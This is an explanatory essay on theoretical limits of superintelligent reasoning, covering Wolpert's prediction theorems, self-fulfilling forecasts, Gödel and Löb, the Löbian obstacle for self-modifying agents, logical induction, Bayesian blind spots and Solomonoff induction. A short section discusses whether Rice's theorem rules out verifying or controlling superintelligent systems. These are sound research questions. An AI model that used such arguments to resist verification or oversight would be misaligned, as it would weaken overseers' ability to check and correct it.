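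This is a diagonal argument, a proof that uses any given reasoner to construct a question which that reasoner must fail to answer correctly. Gödel's theorem about formal systems and a result of Putnam's about learning from experience both rely on diagonal arguments.

Laplace might respond by building a second demon, which could predict the first demon's lamp by listening to the first demon's answer. There would be a lamp that the second demon could not predict, but a third demon could predict that one. Laplace might then appoint an overseer to pass each question to a demon that could answer it. Wolpert replies by treating the overseer and all its demons as one device. This device has a setup and a final answer, so the first demon theorem applies to it. An engineer can create a lamp that the device cannot predict by connecting the lamp to the overseer's final answer.

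The error moves each time Laplace improves his system. Each new demon gets its predecessor's lamp right and its own lamp wrong, and somebody else can predict both. A demon that knows how its own lamp is wired can work out that either answer will be wrong, so the lamp is a known limit for it. The lamp can be a blind spot only for a demon that does not know about the wire. That demon makes what looks like an ordinary forecast and may blame its data when the forecast fails. After a few hundred failures in a row, it would presumably suspect the truth. It could then warn people to expect the opposite of its answer, although it still could not give the right answer itself.

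### Two devices that predict each other

A demon can predict another demon's lamp, but two demons can predict each other only to a limited extent. Wolpert calls two devices *distinguishable* if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. His second demon theorem is that at most one of two distinguishable devices can weakly infer the other.

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007), the fuller account, contains a short proof that two distinguishable devices of this kind cannot each infer the other's answer. Suppose Ann and Bob are two such devices and each can infer the other's answer. Then Ann has a setup that correctly answers "Is Bob's answer yes?", so with that setup her answer always matches his. Bob has a setup that correctly answers "Is Ann's answer no?", so with that setup his answer is always the opposite of hers. Because the devices are distinguishable,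 both setups can occur in the same history. Their answers would then be both the same and different, which is impossible.

It follows that in any set of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest. If two could, they would have to infer each other, which is impossible. Wolpert, partly in jest, calls this and a related result a "monotheism theorem". The related result concerns a stricter ability, in which one device can put another into any setup and infer the resulting answer. No two devices can do this to each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. Wolpert counts one computer at two different times as two devices, so a superintelligence that could do this to every other device at noon could not still do so at one o'clock.

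The second demon theorem allows devices to infer each other in a circle. Ann can infer Bob, Bob can infer Carol, and Carol can infer Ann, as long as at least one combination of their three setups is impossible. Two devices can also infer each other if they share a dial that makes their answers match in one position and differ in another, but sharing the dial means they are not independent.

In 1964 the philosopher Michael Scriven imagined a similar contest between Predictor, who has all the data, laws and calculating power needed to predict people's choices, and Avoider, who has the same resources and wants above all to be unpredictable. Predictor keeps the prediction secret, but Avoider repeats the calculation and does something else. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that Scriven had assumed that both could finish their calculations. The more either one calculates, the more the other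 has to calculate. For any given Avoider there may be a Predictor who can finish, and for any given Predictor there may be an Avoider who can, but it does not follow that there is a pair in which both can finish.

Wolpert's theorem shows that if Predictor and Avoider are distinguishable, they cannot both be certain to get the other right, even with unlimited time and computing power. It does not settle which of them will fail.

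Both demon theorems are about guarantees, and a forecaster may be content to be right nearly always. Wolpert therefore also considers histories with probabilities. For each question, he takes the setup that works best and subtracts the probability of a wrong answer from the probability of a right one. The device's accuracy is the average over the questions. A perfect device scores 1, and one that tosses a coin scores 0. Suppose Ann and Bob each have two setups, which are equally likely and independent of the other's. Then

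(Ann's accuracy about Bob) × (Bob's accuracy about Ann) ≤ 1/4.

Wolpert's introduction describes this as a result about probabilities of error, but the bound applies to accuracies. For instance, both can score 1/2 if each always gets one question right and does no better than chance on the other. If Ann is perfect, Bob scores 0. Her setup makes her answer match his half the time and contradict it the other half. He can't tell which from his own setup, so he can only guess.

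The bound of 1/4 depends heavily on how often each question comes up. Wolpert constructs a case where both accuracies can be arbitrarily close to 1. Each device nearly always gets the question "Is the other's answer yes?" and only rarely "Is the other's answer no?" Errors occur only when the two devices get different questions, which is rare. Under his formula for independent setups, the upper bound on the product of the accuracies similarly rises from 0.25 to about 0.98 if each device gets the "no" question 1% of the time. So two forecasters can predict each other very accurately, even though they cannot both be infallible.

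### What the unanswerable question costs

Wolpert concedes that his limits are often irrelevant, because people usually want to know about something in particular. He also proves that for any single quantity there is a device that infers it, but the proof only defines a device that meets his lenient standard and does not show how to build a useful one. Still, his theorems do not rule out a superintelligence that is right about everything people would normally ask it.

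The first demon theorem applies only to questions whose correct answer depends on the device's own answer. Eclipses don't depend on what astronomers announce, and the shape of a protein doesn't depend on what a computer predicts. A superintelligence could still be wrong about either, for many other reasons.

Wolpert's device must also answer yes or no. A real forecaster could reply, "The lamp will be off if I answer yes and on if I answer no." This is true and tells the engineer everything about the lamp. A device that can choose its answer can also choose whether the lamp comes on, so it seems strange to call it ignorant. A defender of Wolpert could connect the lamp to whatever internal state counts as the device's real conclusion, so that the device could not reach one conclusion and announce another. That restores the theorem, but few things depend on a machine's internal conclusions.

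Many more depend on public ones. Voters read polls, and investors read forecasts, and some of them then change their minds.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some social scientists doubted that a published forecast of human behaviour could be right if people reacted to it. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and independently Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that it could. Suppose a pollster announces that a fraction p of voters support a proposal. Some supporters then think it safe to stay at home, and actual support becomes

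0.8 − 0.5p.

If the pollster announces 80%, support falls to 40%. If the pollster announces 40% instead, support is 60%. To be correct, the announcement has to equal the support that it produces:

p = 0.8 − 0.5p

1.5p = 0.8

p ≈ 0.533

So the pollster should announce 53.3%. The announcement lowers support from 80% by about 26.7 percentage points, to 53.3%. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. The pollster could also find it on paper by starting with 80% and using each result as the next trial announcement. This gives 40%, 60%, 50%, 55%, 52.5% and so on, closing in on 53.3%.

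A fixed point exists whenever actual support changes continuously with the announced figure. Actual support cannot be lower than an announced 0% or higher than an announced 100%, so at some figure from 0% to 100% the announcement and the result must be equal. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

The pollster still has to know how voters will react. Suppose announcing a forecast of p lowers support by 0.6p instead of 0.5p. After an announcement of 53.3%, actual support is 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.533, or about 48%, and the proposal loses even though the pollster expected it to win a majority. This is an ordinary mistake, which the vote count will expose. More intelligence and better data about voters should make such mistakes smaller and rarer.

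However intelligent a forecaster is, it cannot correctly announce whether a listener will turn left or right if the listener always does the opposite of what it announces. Announcing a probability need not help. Suppose the listener turns right whenever the announced chance of turning left is 50% or more, and turns left otherwise. A forecast of 60% then makes the true chance 0%, and a forecast of 40% makes it 100%. There is no fixed point, meaning a forecast that stays correct once announced, because the listener's response jumps from one choice to the other at 50%. If the listener instead tosses a fair coin on hearing "50%", a forecast of 50% is correct. The forecaster could also keep its prediction secret, and it might well be right, at least until the listener learned to do the same calculation.

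A forecaster can also have reason to act against its own prediction. In an example from Brian Skyrms, a psychologist predicts whether you will choose a red box or a blue one, and she is right 90% of the time. She puts one dollar in the box she expects you to choose and ten dollars in the other. Once you settle on red, you have good reason to think the ten dollars are in the blue box, and if you switch to blue, you have the same reason to switch back. You cannot rationally settle on either box, but you understand exactly why, so the difficulty is not a blind spot.

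Self-fulfilling forecasts are more likely to hide an error. Sorensen imagines a weatherman who warns that a midnight tsunami will kill people along the shore. Sightseers come to watch the wave, and some of them drown. Or suppose that a bank will survive if a respected forecaster calls it sound, but will fail if the forecaster predicts failure, because depositors will withdraw their money. Either forecast will be correct, so a forecaster who predicts failure and sees the bank fail may wrongly conclude that it was doomed anyway.

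That conclusion is wrong, but comparing forecasts with outcomes won't reveal the mistake, because the forecasts come true. A forecaster with no other evidence therefore has a blind spot. As with sleep and low mood, an experiment could expose it. The forecaster could keep its predictions secret for a random half of the banks and check whether those banks failed less often than the others. But it would first have to suspect that its predictions affect the banks, and a perfect record gives it little reason to suspect this.

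Greater ability could make this problem worse, because people pay more attention to forecasters who have been right before. An amateur who predicts a bank failure will probably have no effect on the bank, but the same prediction from a superintelligence with a long record of success could lead depositors to empty it within hours.

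## Whether a reasoner can prove that its own reasoning is sound

A forecaster can compare its forecasts with what happens, but checking the reasoning behind them is harder because the check is itself reasoning. Raye concludes from theorems about formal theories that no intelligence can verify its own soundness.

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, and a computer can check every step of a proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers. A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and sound if everything it proves is true.

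### Gödel's second theorem

Gödel found a way to turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He gave every formula and every proof its own number, much as a computer stores a document as one long binary number. For a theory T, "No proof in T ends in 0 = 1" then becomes a statement of arithmetic, which logicians write as Con(T). Gödel's second theorem, published in 1931, is that T cannot prove Con(T) if it meets three conditions:

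- T is consistent.
- A computer program could list T's axioms.
- T contains enough arithmetic to establish basic facts about its own proofs. Peano arithmetic contains more than enough.

The proof uses a sentence G that is equivalent to "T does not prove G".

1. Suppose T proves G. A computer could check that proof, and T is strong enough to reproduce the check, so T also proves "T proves G".
2. But G is equivalent to "T does not prove G", so T has proved a contradiction.
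3. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G.
4. T is strong enough to reproduce steps 1 to 3, so T proves "If Con(T), then G".
5. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, and by steps 1 and 2 it would be inconsistent.

The logician Dan Willard constructed consistent theories of arithmetic that prove their own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem doesn't apply to them because they are too weak. For example, they cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

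The theorem does not make the consistency of arithmetic doubtful, though people sometimes read it that way. A proof of Con(T) in T would not reassure anyone who doubted T's consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. If T meets the second and third conditions, such a proof would show that T is inconsistent.

Our reasons for trusting arithmetic come from outside it. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using a form of induction that Peano arithmetic cannot justify. A simpler argument is that the axioms are true of the whole numbers and the rules lead only from truths to truths, so no proof can end in a falsehood such as 0 = 1.

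Peano arithmetic cannot even express the simpler argument. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, we could use it to construct a sentence equivalent to "This sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was false. A richer language can define truth for arithmetic but not for itself.

Consistency is also a weaker property than soundness. If T is consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that adding the axiom "T is inconsistent" produces a theory that is still consistent, even though the new axiom is false. A reasoner that had somehow verified its own consistency would still have to verify that its conclusions were true.

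### Adding the missing axiom

Someone who trusts T can add Con(T) as an axiom. Call the original theory T₀ and the new one T₁. T₁ proves the consistency of T₀ in one line, but Gödel's theorem applies to T₁ too, so T₁ cannot prove its own consistency. Adding Con(T₁) gives T₂, which cannot prove Con(T₂), and so on. The limit moves at every step, but it is always known, because each theory can prove that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

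We can also combine T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into one theory, usually called T_ω (omega). It cannot prove its own consistency either, so we can add that as an axiom and continue. In work published in 1939, Turing asked how much this would let us prove. For example, nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, Turing's method gives a proof only one step above T_ω.

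The method depends on the program that lists the theories to be combined. We write the program to test Goldbach's conjecture on one even number after another and list the next theory each time a number passes. If a number ever fails, the program lists the theory one step above the whole collection. That theory has "The collection is consistent" as an axiom, so the collection would then prove its own consistency and, by Gödel's theorem, be inconsistent. Since the theory one step above has the collection's consistency as an axiom, it can prove that no number ever fails, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

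This would not help anyone who wondered whether the conjecture was true, because we would already have to know that no even number fails in order to know that the program lists the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on as intended. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that with a stronger axiom at each step, every true statement of arithmetic has a proof somewhere in such a sequence. The same difficulty remains, because we cannot work out from the weaker theories which sequence to follow. A more intelligent reasoner could presumably recognize more of the right sequences, but it would never reach a theory that proved its own consistency.

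### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

We might hope that T could at least prove, for each statement φ (the Greek letter phi), "If T proves φ, then φ is true." In 1955 Martin Löb showed that T can prove this only when it can also prove φ itself. His theorem follows from Gödel's:

1. Suppose T proves "If T proves φ, then φ."
2. Add "φ is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves "T does not prove φ."
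3. If T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" creates no contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is inconsistent.
5. Adding "φ is false" to T therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves φ.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) applies this to programs that design their own successors. Suppose a program controls a dam's floodgates and takes an action only after proving in T that it is safe for the town downstream. The program could hand over control to a faster one that follows the same rule and also uses T. The new program will face water levels that nobody has foreseen, so the old one can't check each of its actions in advance. Instead, the old program has to prove in T that whatever the new one does will be safe.

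1. The old program can prove that if the new program takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe.
2. It needs to conclude that the action *is* safe.
3. For that, it needs "If T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe", for every action the new program might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T also proves safe. It cannot prove it for an action that would flood the town, unless T is unsound.

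So the old program cannot rule out that its successor will find a proof in T that a disastrous action is safe. It cannot approve the handover, even though it reasons in the same way as its successor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. The term "tiling" describes an agent that produces similar or better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

The old program could approve a successor that used a weaker theory, if its own theory proved the weaker one sound. But each generation would have a weaker theory than the one before. The old program could also keep running and check every proof that the new one found. Once it has a proof that an action is safe, it doesn't need the general principle. But it would have to check the proofs before the water rose, which defeats much of the purpose of a faster successor.

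The obstacle is serious for an agent that accepts only proof, but few reasoners are that strict. For example, an engineer who retires from the dam hands it over to a colleague with a good record, without requiring proof that the colleague's reasoning is sound.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Standard probability theory does not help a reasoner that is unsure about mathematics, because it requires certainty about every logical truth. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, a reasoner that obeys the theory must be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has not calculated the digit.

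Their alternative treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents on some day means a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps publishing proved theorems. Suppose a computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and shares in the three answers cost 50, 40 and 30 cents on the same day. A trader could sell one of each for $1.20, pay out one dollar when the answer became known, and keep 20 cents. If such chances kept coming, the trader could make unlimited profits.

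Roughly, a logical inductor is a sequence of prices that allows no efficient trading strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such sequences exist by giving an algorithm that produces one. For remote digits of π with no efficiently detectable pattern, the algorithm learns to give each possible value a probability of about 10%. It also learns to predict its own probabilities.

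The statement "The market will give this statement a probability below 80% on day n" refers to its own price. If the price is below 80 cents, the statement is true and the share is underpriced. If the price is 80 cents or more, the statement is false and the share is worthless. No price is accurate, just as no announced probability was accurate for the listener who turned right on hearing 50% or more. As n grows, a logical inductor's price for such statements gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be above or below.

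Roughly speaking, the self-trust theorem shows that if a logical inductor is given that it will later assign a statement a probability above 95%, it assigns the statement at least 95% now. This holds even if it would otherwise consider the statement improbable. The theorem blurs the 95% threshold slightly to avoid problems with self-referential statements. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), describes logical inductors as placing "strong trust in their own reasoning process".

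Self-trust alone is weak evidence of good judgment, since someone with bad judgment who never changes his mind also trusts his future opinions. It is stronger evidence in a logical inductor, because other theorems show that its probabilities become accurate in many respects. But these results only describe the long run. We could set every probability to zero on day 23, and the sequence would still qualify as a logical inductor, so the definition doesn't guarantee good judgment on the day when a successor needs approval. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and it does not make decisions.

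A logical inductor also never becomes certain that its underlying theory is consistent. For any proof length we can compute, such as a billion symbols, it becomes confident that no proof up to that length contains a contradiction. But the probability it gives to there being no contradiction at all settles strictly between 0 and 1, because the theory can neither prove nor disprove that statement.

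Later work has not shown that an agent that trusts its own later opinions will also approve a successor. Daily Alignment's *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated working note, considers an agent that predicts its future best choice only approximately. The error carries over into the final result without growing. However, this does not guarantee that the agent will approve a suitable successor, and the error would remain an obstacle unless it shrank towards zero as the agent learned.

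Working self-improving programs mostly do not use proofs. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a later paper by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, studies coding agents that edit their own code. Such systems usually keep developing whichever version scores best on programming tests, assuming it will also produce the best successors. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for further self-improvement. A program that chose its successors by score alone could therefore miss the more promising ones, and the score would not reveal the mistake.

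### What Rice's theorem rules out

People who argue that nobody could prove an AI system safe also often cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem is that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no single method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it would ever open the floodgates. Take any program Q that does not control the gates, and write a new program that runs Q and then opens them. The new program opens the gates if and only if Q finishes, so the checker could also tell whether Q finishes. Turing proved that no method can do this for all programs, so the checker cannot exist.

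Greater intelligence would not remove this limit. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that a superintelligence would be a physical device and that, under known physics, no such device can compute anything a Turing machine cannot.

But the theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, so the safety of a particular program may still be provable. For example, a program that only prints "hello" clearly will not open the gates. An engineer can also write a controller that is easy to check, and a checker can reject every program it cannot prove safe, including some that are safe. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. The proof assumed, among other things, that the hardware worked.

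Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that impossibility results of this kind "deny 100%-guarantees for security". This is right if a guarantee has to cover the hardware, the specification and the proof method itself, but it does not follow that we can prove nothing important about a given system. Fox disputes a 2021 argument by Alfonseca and colleagues that nobody can solve the general problem of controlling superintelligent machines. He finds that Rice's theorem does not, in general, show that it is impossible to decide whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being contained or moral. Deciding this may still be impossible for some traits.

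A superintelligence could apply the same methods to its own code. It might prove that it never writes to a certain file, or that one of its subroutines always sorts a list correctly. Löb's theorem prevents it only from proving in general that whatever it proves is true.

### Whether a perfect reasoner should doubt itself

Unlike a formal theory, a person can get evidence that their reasoning has gone wrong. In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, Christensen (2007) imagines that he has proved a theorem of logic and checked the proof several times. He has made mistakes before when balancing his checkbook, so he should not bet his house against a nickel that the proof is correct. But the theorem is a logical truth, so the usual rules of probability require him to be completely certain of it. He might well be able to feel certain, but it would be irrational for him to do so.

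In a more extreme case, a trusted colleague tells him that his friend Jocko has been putting a drug in people's coffee. It makes 99% of people very prone to errors in reasoning, and they notice nothing except sweaty palms. Christensen has just had coffee with Jocko, and his palms are sweaty, although that might be excitement about the theorem. If we assume that affected people get such proofs right half the time and the immune 1% always do, the chance that his proof is correct is

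0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505,

or about 50%.

He might argue that because his proof establishes the theorem, it also shows that he was not mistaken in believing it, but so could a drugged person with a faulty proof. A theory's proof of its own consistency has the same weakness. Christensen holds that even someone who happens to be immune, and whose proof is flawless, should become less confident on hearing about the coffee.

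Even a superintelligence that never made a mistake in logic might have evidence that it sometimes does. Ignoring that evidence would be dogmatic, but taking it into account would make the superintelligence less than certain of some logical truths, which breaks the rules of probability. Christensen concludes that the ideals of rationality conflict for agents with limited information.

Others think an ideal reasoner would be certain of its own perfection. Jordan Howard Sobel defended a view of this kind, and some philosophers hold that anyone who has assessed the evidence correctly should stand by the result. This may describe a perfect reasoner well, but it is risky advice because people who have assessed the evidence badly will follow it too.

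It is hard to say how much a reasoner should doubt its own reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses a witness who saw somebody at close range and then learns that eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident, especially under stress. The witness has good evidence about who was there and good evidence against trusting it, but no obvious general rule for weighing the two. Any such rule could also be doubted. Christensen's *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty* defends theories that sometimes make it rational to doubt the theories themselves. Critics call such theories self-defeating, but Christensen replies that the standard objections rely on principles we have good reason to question.

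Self-doubt need not undermine everything else a reasoner knows. In *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Christensen describes Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which comes from using reliable faculties such as perception, and reflective knowledge. A child can know that a dog is in the garden without a theory of how eyesight works. If a superintelligence's methods are reliable, it could likewise know a great deal without being able to prove them reliable.

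### Using a mind to examine itself

The American philosopher William Alston asked how we could show that our senses are reliable. We can argue that they have usually been right in the past, but we need our senses to check that record. For example, we can use a thermometer to check whether a room is as warm as it feels, but we rely on our eyes to read it. Alston called this kind of argument epistemically circular because we rely on the senses to establish its premises, even though "the senses are reliable" is not one of those premises.

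Alston thought that if the senses are in fact reliable, the premises of such an argument can still be well founded, and so can its conclusion. But a fortune-teller can use the same kind of argument, consulting a crystal ball to confirm the crystal ball's past successes, so we can't use it to tell whether to trust the senses or the crystal ball.

Some checks of one's own reasoning avoid this circularity. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers someone who works out several logical proofs in their head and finds that each leads to a conclusion they already knew, independently of the proofs, to be true. The person can reasonably infer that they are good at proofs of this kind, because the check could have failed.

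But the independent knowledge comes from some other method, which also needs checking, and eventually one has to use the methods one is checking. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky begins by asking why he believes the Sun will rise tomorrow. He could appeal to past sunrises, or to the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts. But the principle's record of success is also in the past, so appealing to it raises Hume's problem of induction again. His answer is to examine his mind using all of its present intelligence, because he has no other mind to use.

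He does not claim that this would persuade every possible mind. He imagines creatures that think the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their predictions keep failing, and when someone asks why they don't give up the rule, they answer that it has never worked before. By their own standards, this is a good reason to expect it to work next time, so a mind can agree with itself and still reason badly.

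A reasoner learns more when its own checks disagree than when they agree. Suppose Ann adds 7, 8 and 5, and believes that 7 + 8 is 16. Adding down the column, she gets 21. Adding up it, she starts with 5 + 8, which is 13, and gets 20. Because the totals differ, she knows that something is wrong, even though she has used only her own arithmetic. But if her arithmetic is correct and she has misread the 5 as a 6, she gets 21 in both directions. A superintelligence could add the column in many more ways and would catch many more mistakes, but it would have to look at the page again to catch the misread digit.

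## Hypotheses that a reasoner gives no chance

Rereading the evidence helps a reasoner that has misread it, but not one that read it and calculated correctly but left out the true explanation from the start.

The standard rule for learning from evidence is Bayes' theorem. Before seeing the evidence, a reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability, called its prior. It then multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a detective gives the butler a one-in-a-million chance of being the murderer, then finds evidence that is a million times more probable if the butler did it than if anyone else did. The butler now has about a 50% chance of being guilty. If a second detective had given the butler no chance at all, the same evidence would leave him at zero, because zero multiplied by any number is zero, and she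 would arrest whichever other suspect best fitted the evidence.

### A coin with the wrong hypotheses

Suppose a reasoner is certain that a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. The coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. The natural logarithm of the odds therefore rises or falls by about 0.85 with each toss.

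After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, the square root of the number of tosses. If the coin has landed heads 5,050 times, the reasoner's odds in favour of a 70% chance of heads over a 30% chance are (7/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10³⁶, to 1. If it has landed heads 4,950 times, the reasoner is just as sure of 30%.

More tosses do not help. After a million, the log-odds are typically about 850 from zero. The lead keeps changing between heads and tails, so the reasoner swings between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, credit Robert Berk with showing in 1966 that the swings can go on forever when two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth.

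More computing power would only give the odds to more decimal places. Bayes' theorem compares the hypotheses only with each other. A 70% coin has less than a 1 in 10³⁶⁰ chance of landing heads as few as 5,050 times in 10,000. But a 30% coin is even less likely to land heads exactly 5,050 times, so the reasoner settles on 70%.

Suppose the reasoner had given the fair coin a prior of one in a million. After 160 tosses, split evenly between heads and tails, it would consider the fair coin more probable than the other two hypotheses together. After 400 such tosses, the odds in favour of the fair coin would be more than a billion to one. So even a tiny prior is enough to remove this blind spot quickly.

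### Giving every computable hypothesis a chance

An obvious remedy is to leave nothing out. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that comes close. In a simple version, a hypothesis is any computer program that calculates the probability of the next observation from the previous ones. Every such program gets some weight, and shorter programs usually get more. The reasoner then predicts with a weighted average of all the programs, which statisticians call a mixture:

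M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + w₃P₃(x) + …

Here x is a sequence of observations, P₁(x) is the probability that program 1 gives to the whole sequence, and w₁ is the weight of program 1. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

M(x) ≥ wᵢPᵢ(x)

Mathematicians call this property dominance, and it limits how often the mixture can predict badly. Suppose one program perfectly predicts a sequence of heads and tails, and its weight is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. The program always gives the observed sequence a probability of 1, so M(x) can never fall below 1/2²⁰. Each time the mixture gives the actual outcome a probability of 50% or less, M(x) falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 20 times, however long the sequence continues.

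We cannot tell from the bound when the mistakes will come. A short program can print a billion zeros and then switch to ones, and the mixture will probably fail to predict the switch.

*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a more general result for predictions with probabilities. Suppose a predictor receives a penalty of −log p each time it gives probability p to what happens. On every sequence, the mixture's total penalty then exceeds that of program i by at most −log wᵢ. This holds even if the world follows no computable rule, so the mixture still does nearly as well as any program one could have used instead.

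This is a strong case that superintelligence removes blind spots. A standard textbook on the subject, which Sterkenburg quotes, suggests that Solomonoff's proposal "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to Hume's problem of induction.

### When reasoners with different priors agree

Solomonoff's method leaves the choice of priors open, but people with different priors often come to agree after seeing the same evidence. Suppose Ann thinks a coin is nine times as likely to have a 30% chance of heads as a 70% chance, and Bob thinks the reverse. They watch 20 tosses, of which 14 land heads. Ann now believes with a probability of about 99% that the coin's chance of heads is 70%, and Bob with a probability of about 99.99%.

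In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind. If neither of two reasoners gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible, each must be certain that their forecasts will converge as they see the same evidence. The theorem also applies to a reasoner and the true process. Solomonoff's mixture gives some probability to everything any of its programs allows, so if one of those programs describes the true process, the mixture's forecasts will almost certainly approach the true probabilities.

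The condition is essential. If the coin is fair and lands heads 5,050 times in 10,000, Ann and Bob will agree almost perfectly that it is a 70% coin. Their agreement shows only that they chose from the same hypotheses.

The theorem can also make a reasoner overconfident. Gelman and Shalizi point out that a Bayesian reasoner whose prior excludes the truth still gives zero probability to the data on which it would fail to find the truth. Ann, for instance, is certain that the proportion of heads will approach either 30% or 70% in the long run, so she gives no chance to an even split, which would prove her wrong.

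The philosopher Gordon Belot raised a similar objection in "Bayesian Orgulity" (2013), whose title uses an old word for pride. He considered open-minded reasoners, who spread their probability over all the available hypotheses. The convergence theorems imply that these reasoners must be certain they will reach the truth, even when most possible sequences of data, by one standard mathematical measure, would make them fail. Adam Elga replied that this follows only if probabilities must add up in the usual way over infinitely many possibilities, which some Bayesians deny. Those Bayesians can consistently doubt that they will reach the truth, but the rules don't require them to.

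### Putnam's sequence

In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that nobody could build a universal predictor. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to develop a formal logic of learning from experience. Putnam required that a learning method eventually pick up any pattern a computer could generate, and that a computer be able to carry it out. He proved that no method can meet both requirements.

The proof is a diagonal argument. Take any computable predictor and construct a sequence of heads and tails as follows:

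1. Calculate the predictor's probability of heads on the next toss.
2. If it is 50% or more, make the toss tails. Otherwise, make it heads.
3. Add the result to the predictor's data and repeat.

A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor. But the predictor never gives the actual outcome a probability above 50%, so it never learns the pattern.

For example, a famous rule of Laplace's estimates the probability of heads as the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses so far plus two. The construction then begins like this:

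| Toss | Heads so far | Predicted probability of heads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | Tails |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | Heads |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | Tails |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | Heads |

The sequence alternates between heads and tails, which is easy to notice. But Laplace's rule keeps giving heads a probability of about 50%, and half the tosses are heads, so someone who only compared the forecasts with the overall frequency would find nothing wrong.

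We can add alternation to the predictor's hypotheses, but the improved predictor will fail on a different sequence, much as each of Laplace's demons failed on its own lamp. Ord and Kieu make a similar point about computing machines in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*. By this measure, greater ability moves the blind spot.

It is less clear how often anyone would meet such a sequence. Unless there is a shortcut, as there is for Laplace's rule, generating the sequence takes at least as much calculation as running the predictor. Few natural processes would carry out that calculation, but a rival of similar power might do so to fool a superintelligence.

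Solomonoff's mixture escapes Putnam's argument because no computer can calculate it. No program can list exactly the programs that always produce an answer, so no program can average over them all. In the 1970s Leonid Levin formalized a version that also includes programs that may run forever without producing an answer. A computer can approximate the probability that this version assigns to a whole sequence from below, with estimates that never get worse.

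Sterkenburg shows why this does not rescue the idea. To predict the next observation, the reasoner has to divide one of these probabilities by another. Its estimates of the result converge to the right answer in the limit, but they can get worse before they get better, and nobody can generally tell how close they are. At some point the reasoner has to stop and use its current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could decide, the reasoner cannot carry out the method. Assuming a more powerful kind of computer does not help either, because similar arguments apply at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of computability.

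Defenders often call Solomonoff's method a gold standard that real systems should approximate. Sterkenburg replies that *any* computable predictor counts as an approximation of it, given a suitable choice of programming language. The advice to approximate it then amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks it is more useful to ask which assumptions a learning method makes and where they hold.

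Putnam also wanted the language of the hypotheses to be rich enough for science, so it must include arithmetic. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examine a well-known system that gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of one. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no computer can calculate them. Mercier and colleagues then try a weaker system based on what is provable instead of what is true. Arithmetic can define some of its probabilities, but a computer still cannot calculate them.

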